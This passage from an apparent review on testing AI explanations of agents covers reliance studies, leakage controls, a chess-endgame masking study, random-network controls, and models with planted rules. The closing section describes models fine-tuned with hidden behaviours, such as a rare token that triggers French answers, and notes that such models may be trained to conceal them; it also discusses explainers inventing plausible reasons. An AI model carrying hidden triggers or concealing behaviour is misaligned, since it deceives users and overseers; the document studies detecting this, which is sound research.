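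The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. People said V3's one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning. But V3 had not produced the answer and was used to argue that the answer was correct. R1's written reasoning may not be faithful either, but it at least came from the system that answered. People accepted 87% of R1's answers when they found its reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their verdicts were correct less often in the first case (56%) than in the second (67%). Most of the answers in the second group were wrong, so a confusing explanation may have been a useful warning sign.

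Background knowledge helped far more than any of the explanations. People who said they knew the answer to a problem judged R1's answer correctly 80% of the time with no explanation. Those who said they could not solve the problem were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The one-sided argument raised this to 51%, the arguments for and against to 57%, and the full reasoning to 59%.

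### Warnings, sources and follow-up questions

General attempts to make people more careful seem to help only a little. Palod and colleagues cite research by Bo, Wan and Anderson, who tested several interventions on people taking advice from language models. The interventions reduced over-reliance but did not make people better at following the advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. A warning that explanations may be false could easily have the same effect, because it doesn't help readers tell which ones are false.

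Giving people evidence they can check looks more promising than giving them an explanation alone. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models (2025)* found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation could also reduce over-reliance if people noticed them.

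For a game-playing agent, a demonstration may be the nearest thing to a source. If an explainer writes that the engineer went east to clear rubble, it could add a clip of what the engineer does when the rubble is gone. A non-expert can check that clip without knowing anything about neural networks. The explainer could also present the case against its own account, such as that an engineer who wanted to explore would have made the same move. Both suggestions extrapolate from studies of question answering and would need testing with agents.

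Follow-up questions are another natural remedy, and Admoni and colleagues list them as future work. The Frogger players' audience could not challenge a rationale or ask for a different one. Ehsan and colleagues point to research in which being able to do so made users more satisfied, but satisfaction is again a form of preference. The value of a follow-up answer depends on how the explainer produces it. The account of the chess coach's mistake, for example, only sounded reasonable. An explainer that runs the agent again before it replies, as FAX does when it tests a draft, can give the user new evidence.

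### From small grids to harder tasks

The size of the gains in these studies probably won't carry over to complex agents. Each of the rescue team's hand-written strategies fits in a sentence, but the descriptions that helped the chess students had to name specific moves. The participants also matter. Zhang and colleagues found that age and command of English affected some of their results, but they drew no firm conclusions because nearly all the participants were students.

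The gap between liking an explanation and learning from it is more likely to be general. It appeared among students predicting what a rescue team would do, online participants identifying agents in a grid world, and high-school graduates judging exam answers. The three studies used different explanations and tests, and had different weaknesses.

Errors in explanations are likely to be harder to detect outside small grids. In the rescue study, a participant could look at the map to see whether a room contained rubble. A beginner who reads that a Go move builds "strong positional influence" has no similar way to check. But all these studies gave people only a brief encounter with the explainer. Someone who works with an agent for months might learn which explanations to distrust, as long as they regularly see whether the agent does what the explanations implied.

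## Controls that reveal an invented explanation

Most people won't use an agent long enough to learn which explanations to distrust, and they often miss errors in them, so someone has to test the explainer beforehand. The usual test is whether readers predict the agent's behavior better after reading the explanation, but they can do so even if the explainer made up the reasons it gave.

Suppose an explainer writes that a maze agent "turned left because the exit is on the left". A reader asked which way the agent turned can copy the answer from the sentence, and would probably have guessed left anyway if the map shows the exit. The sentence would also fit almost any agent that can solve mazes, so readers learn very little about this one.

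Each of these problems has a control, a comparison that shows how high the score would be without any knowledge of this particular agent.

| Problem | Control |
|---|---|
| The text gives away the answer | Remove the wording that does so and test again |
| The reader already knows the task | Test the same reader without the explanation |
| The same story fits any agent | Give the reader an explanation of a different agent |

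### When the text gives away the answer

Researchers call the first problem leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* detects it by showing a reader, in this case a language model, the explanation without the question. One question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone can pick "exhaustion" from the list of answers without seeing the question, so the text leaks. The researchers calculate the gain from leaking texts and from other texts separately, then average the two:

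score = ½ × (gain from leaking texts + gain from other texts)

Suppose 80 of 100 texts leak and raise accuracy from 50% to 100%, while the other 20 lower it from 50% to 40%. The overall gain is 38 points, but the adjusted score is (50 − 10) ÷ 2, or 20. In the study, the reader predicted 93.7% of one model's answers about pairs of sentences, but the adjusted score was −15.8 points because the texts that didn't leak tended to mislead the reader.

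Half of the adjusted score still comes from texts that leak the answer. *RORA* (2024) reports that existing measures give inflated scores to explanations that merely restate the answer. Reporting the gain from non-leaking texts separately is safer. In the invented example, that gain is −10 points.

Leakage is a fault in the test, not necessarily in the explanation. Explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one set of questions and 97% in another, and a chess commentator can hardly explain a move without naming it. But leakage also affects which explanations people like. When crowd workers rated explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the text gave away the answer.

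Hiding the names of the answers doesn't solve the problem. Poché and colleagues replaced categories such as "surgeon" and "dentist" with numbered labels, so that the reader couldn't classify each text on its own. As a control, they added an explanation that only named the category. This told the reader which label meant "surgeon", and it scored higher than all the real explanations they tested. The equivalent in chess would be "It moved its rook to e4". A method that can't outscore such an explanation hasn't been shown to convey any reasons.

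### Two hundred chess endgames

In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) measured how much a chess explanation conveys once the move is hidden. Language models chose a move in each of 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess and explained it in three styles: a brief reason, a step-by-step calculation and a lesson. The main tests used explanations by GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

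A program then masked the moves in the text. Strict masking removed chess notation and direct mentions of the move. Maximal masking also removed the names of squares and any words about promoting a pawn. Another language model, acting as the reader, received the position and the masked text and had to name the move GPT-4.1-mini had chosen.

Parfenova ran controls on 50 of the puzzles with two readers. The table shows how often each reader's first answer was right.

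| What the reader saw | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and strictly masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and maximally masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Board and another puzzle's explanation | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Nearly all the success with the full text came from wording that gave away the move. Across about 150 explanations, Llama recovered roughly four more moves with the strictly masked text than with the board alone, and Qwen two more. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

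The readers often failed to name a usable move, which counted as a wrong answer. The pattern is the same when only usable replies are counted. Among those, Llama recovered 78% of the moves from the full text, 17% from the strictly masked text and 9% from the board alone.

These low scores don't prove that the masked explanations were empty. Both readers were weak at chess and almost never found a puzzle's solution from the board alone, so they may have missed hints that a good player would have used. Masking is also hard to get right. In a sample of 60 explanations, strict masking left words about promotion, which could hint at the move, in 57%. Maximal masking removed these words, but in a pawn ending, promotion may be the whole reason for a move.

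Chess vocabulary was a poor sign of good reasoning. In pawn endings, readers recovered 55% of the moves when the explanation used a term typical of such endings, and 26% when it didn't. But the moves were correct only slightly more often when the explanation used such a term, at 14% compared with 11%.

Parfenova also had another model, Qwen2.5-32B, rank every legal move in the 50 positions by probability. The next table shows how often the puzzle's correct move was among the model's top three.

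| Style of explanation | Board only | With the masked explanation | With another puzzle's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief reason | 42% | 36% | 26% |
| Calculation | 40% | 42% | 22% |
| Lesson | 36% | 36% | 30% |

Explanations taken from other puzzles made the correct move less probable relative to the alternatives, and for the first two styles the drop is too large to attribute to chance. The calculations add 2 points compared with showing the board alone, but comparing only the last two columns would make the gain look like 20, because the wrong explanations cause a drop of 18. A test that swaps explanations therefore also needs a condition with no explanation.

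### What carries over to explaining another agent

The models in this study explained their own moves. On the full set of 200 puzzles, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 38% to 39% of its own moves from strictly masked text, while Llama and Qwen recovered 6% to 10%. GPT-4.1-mini's higher rate may reflect self-knowledge, or the model may choose the same move again when it sees the same board. The results can't settle which, because Parfenova ran the board-only control with Llama and Qwen but not with GPT-4.1-mini.

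The controls apply directly to an explainer that describes another agent, but the scores probably don't. GPT-4.1-mini found the correct move in fewer than 10% of the puzzles, and about half of its answers were illegal or unreadable, so it often had no good reason to give. An explainer with access to Stockfish's variations has much better material to base its explanations on.

A strong engine's move is usually the best on the board, so a reader who plays well will find it without an explanation. Testing the explanation therefore requires positions where the engine makes a mistake or chooses among several equally good moves.

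### What the reader would have guessed

Readers in the no-explanation condition should see everything the other readers see except the explanation. Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline in which the predictor didn't see the model's first answer. With that baseline, the smallest Qwen model showed the largest gain in its family, although its explanations were the least useful by the normal measure. This model gives the same answer to nearly every question in a set, so seeing one answer helps the predictor a lot, and the weaker baseline counts that help as a gain from the explanation.

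Researchers also need to remeasure the baseline whenever the agent changes. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to act more consistently with the rules it states. Accuracy then rose from 73.0% to 78.5% among predictors who never saw the rules, because the model's behaviour had become more predictable in general. Researchers using the old baseline would have wrongly credited the explanations with that 5.5-point gain.

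### Another agent's explanation

Beating the baseline still doesn't show that an explanation is about this agent. Here is an example with invented figures, in which a reader chooses between two possible actions in 1,000 changed situations:

| What the reader gets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% |
| An explanation of this agent | 62% |
| An explanation of another agent | 60% |

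The gain of 12 points divides into two parts:

general gain = 60 − 50 = 10 points

agent-specific gain = 62 − 60 = 2 points

The 10 points come from things that are true of both agents, such as the rules of the game or what any sensible player would do. Only 2 points are specific to this agent, and they may be due to chance. With 1,000 independent predictions in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +6 points. An interval around 2 points would exclude zero only with roughly 4,600 predictions per condition.

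A small difference can also mean that the two agents behave alike. To check this, the researcher can count the situations in which they act differently. If there are only 200 of these, and all 20 extra correct predictions fall among them, the right explanation raises prediction accuracy by 10 percentage points in those situations.

The two agents should also have taken the same action in the situation that the text explains. Otherwise the reader may reject the wrong text because it describes a different action. Mayne and colleagues matched answers this way when they swapped language models' self-explanations. The advantage of a model's own explanation ranged from 4.6 points of normalized gain for breast cancer to 0.9 for moral dilemmas. A single average can therefore hide subjects in which the explanations are almost entirely generic.

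Their swap changes both which model the text describes and which model wrote it. When one AI system explains others, the same explainer can write about both agents, so only the agent changes. This also avoids a problem that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises about tools that read activations. Even without self-knowledge, a model may describe its own activations better than another model can because it already works with numbers in that form.

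The three Crafter agents would suit a test of this kind. If an account of the Pacifist predicts the Item Hoarder's actions as well as the Pacifist's, it leaves out what makes the Pacifist different. Without the decision tree's rules, GPT-4 would probably have failed such a test in the search-and-rescue grid. Hard negatives test descriptions of activations in a similar way, by swapping in the description of a very similar text.

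### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a great many spots without correcting for those that would match by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar false findings. It recommends running the same method on copies of the network with random weights. These copies have the network's structure but none of its training, so if the method does just as well on them, its result is not evidence of anything the network learned. The paper turns this into a statistical test:

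p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (number of random copies + 1)

If 2 of 100 random copies score at least as well as the trained network, p is 3 ÷ 101, or about 0.03. Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them scores as well as the trained network.

The paper applies the test to probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already available in the numbers that represent each word, but a successful probe on those layers is not evidence that training put it there.

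Written descriptions can fail in the same way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features in language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored the description by whether it helped a language model recognise the tokens that activate the feature. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. *SAEBench* (2025) likewise found that a trained model scored only slightly higher than a random one.

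Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, probably because even a random network passes on some of the structure of its input. A description such as "active on the word 'bank'" can therefore be true but show nothing about what the network has learned. When the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of words, the scores fell to about chance, so the scoring method does reject some descriptions.

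Chess may be easier in this respect. Heap and colleagues cite research in which sparse autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because any particular concept appears only rarely in language, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

A simple control for an explainer that sees only behaviour is to show it an untrained agent's play and ask it to explain the agent's strategy. A good explainer should report that the moves show no clear purpose. If it describes a plan instead, its accounts of trained agents deserve little trust.

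A random network can also be too easy a test, because its activations may look so unlike the trained agent's that a verbalizer produces obvious nonsense. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other options, including randomizing only one part of the network and using a partly trained copy. With a partly trained chess program, researchers could check whether the explainer credits it with skills that the program learned only later in training. If the explainer said that an early version of AlphaZero was careful about king safety, it would probably be describing good chess instead of the program.

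Passing these tests rules out only the possibility that any network would have produced the same result. Several incompatible explanations may still fit the trained network equally well.

### Agents with a planted rule

The controls so far show when an explanation is empty or generic, but not whether it is right. To test that, researchers need agents with known rules, such as the rescue team whose rules Zhang and colleagues wrote by hand.

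Researchers can plant a behaviour in a trained network by training it further. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used eight versions of the language model Qwen3-14B to test how well models' reports reveal such behaviour. In one version, a rare token in the prompt makes the model answer entirely in French. In another, a request to count the words in a sentence makes the model rephrase the request instead of answering it. One of the eight has no planted behaviour, to test whether the method reports hidden behaviour where none exists.

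That clean version is essential, because an explainer that suspects everything will find every planted rule. A fair score is

detection = share of altered agents for which it names the rule − share of clean agents for which it names the rule

Suppose, again with invented figures, that researchers train ten copies of a chess engine to avoid exchanging bishops and leave ten others unchanged. If the explainer reports a preference for keeping bishops in eight of the altered copies and seven of the unaltered ones, its detection score is only 0.10. Many chess players value bishops, so the explainer could have produced this explanation from general knowledge. An odder rule, such as never moving a rook to the b-file, would be harder to guess.

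The facts an agent knows can also serve as a control. For example, Li and colleagues tested verbalizers on agents whose knowledge differed from the verbalizer's own.

Planted behaviour has its own weaknesses. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that an altered model must show the behaviour reliably and otherwise remain as capable as the original. The earlier studies it compares reported how often the behaviour appeared, but few checked whether the model's activations still looked natural. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) adds that planting can exaggerate a behaviour, which may make it too easy to find unless researchers also train the model to conceal it. An explainer that finds a crude planted rule may therefore still miss subtler rules that a model has learned naturally.

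The network may also have learned a different rule from the intended one, like the maze agent that heads for the corner. A researcher who doesn't know this may mark a correct explanation wrong. Researchers should therefore test the altered agent in varied situations before using it to grade an explainer.

### An order for the controls

It makes sense to start with the controls that need the fewest resources. The first three need only a reader, some explanations and a record of what the agents did, while the last two require extra networks or agents.

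| Order | Control | Sign of failure | What the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same reader, no explanation | Predictions are just as accurate | The text adds nothing that this reader can use |
| 2 | Masked text, and the text without the situation | The gain disappears under masking, or the text alone gives the answer | The text may convey the action without any reasons |
| 3 | Explanation of another agent | It helps just as much | The account is generic, or the agents are too alike |
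| 4 | Random or partly trained network | The method produces an equally good account | The account describes the task or the input, not what the agent learned |
| 5 | Planted rule, with a clean copy | The explainer misses the rule, or reports it in the clean copy | It can't detect the rule, or it invents one |

A failure at the first step may be due to the reader, so a stronger reader or situations where the agent does something unusual may help. At the second step, a lighter mask can show whether the program also removed part of the reason. FAX checks single claims by editing the agent's situation. This is most useful after the third step, when there is some evidence that the text is about this agent.

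An explainer may miss the planted rule because it lacks evidence. A rule that applies only after a rare trigger will not appear in a short record of ordinary behaviour. Researchers can repeat the test with a longer record, then let the explainer query the agent, and then give it access to the agent's activations. If the explainer names the rule only after it can query the agent, readers should not rely on its accounts based on recorded behaviour alone to reveal rules of that kind.
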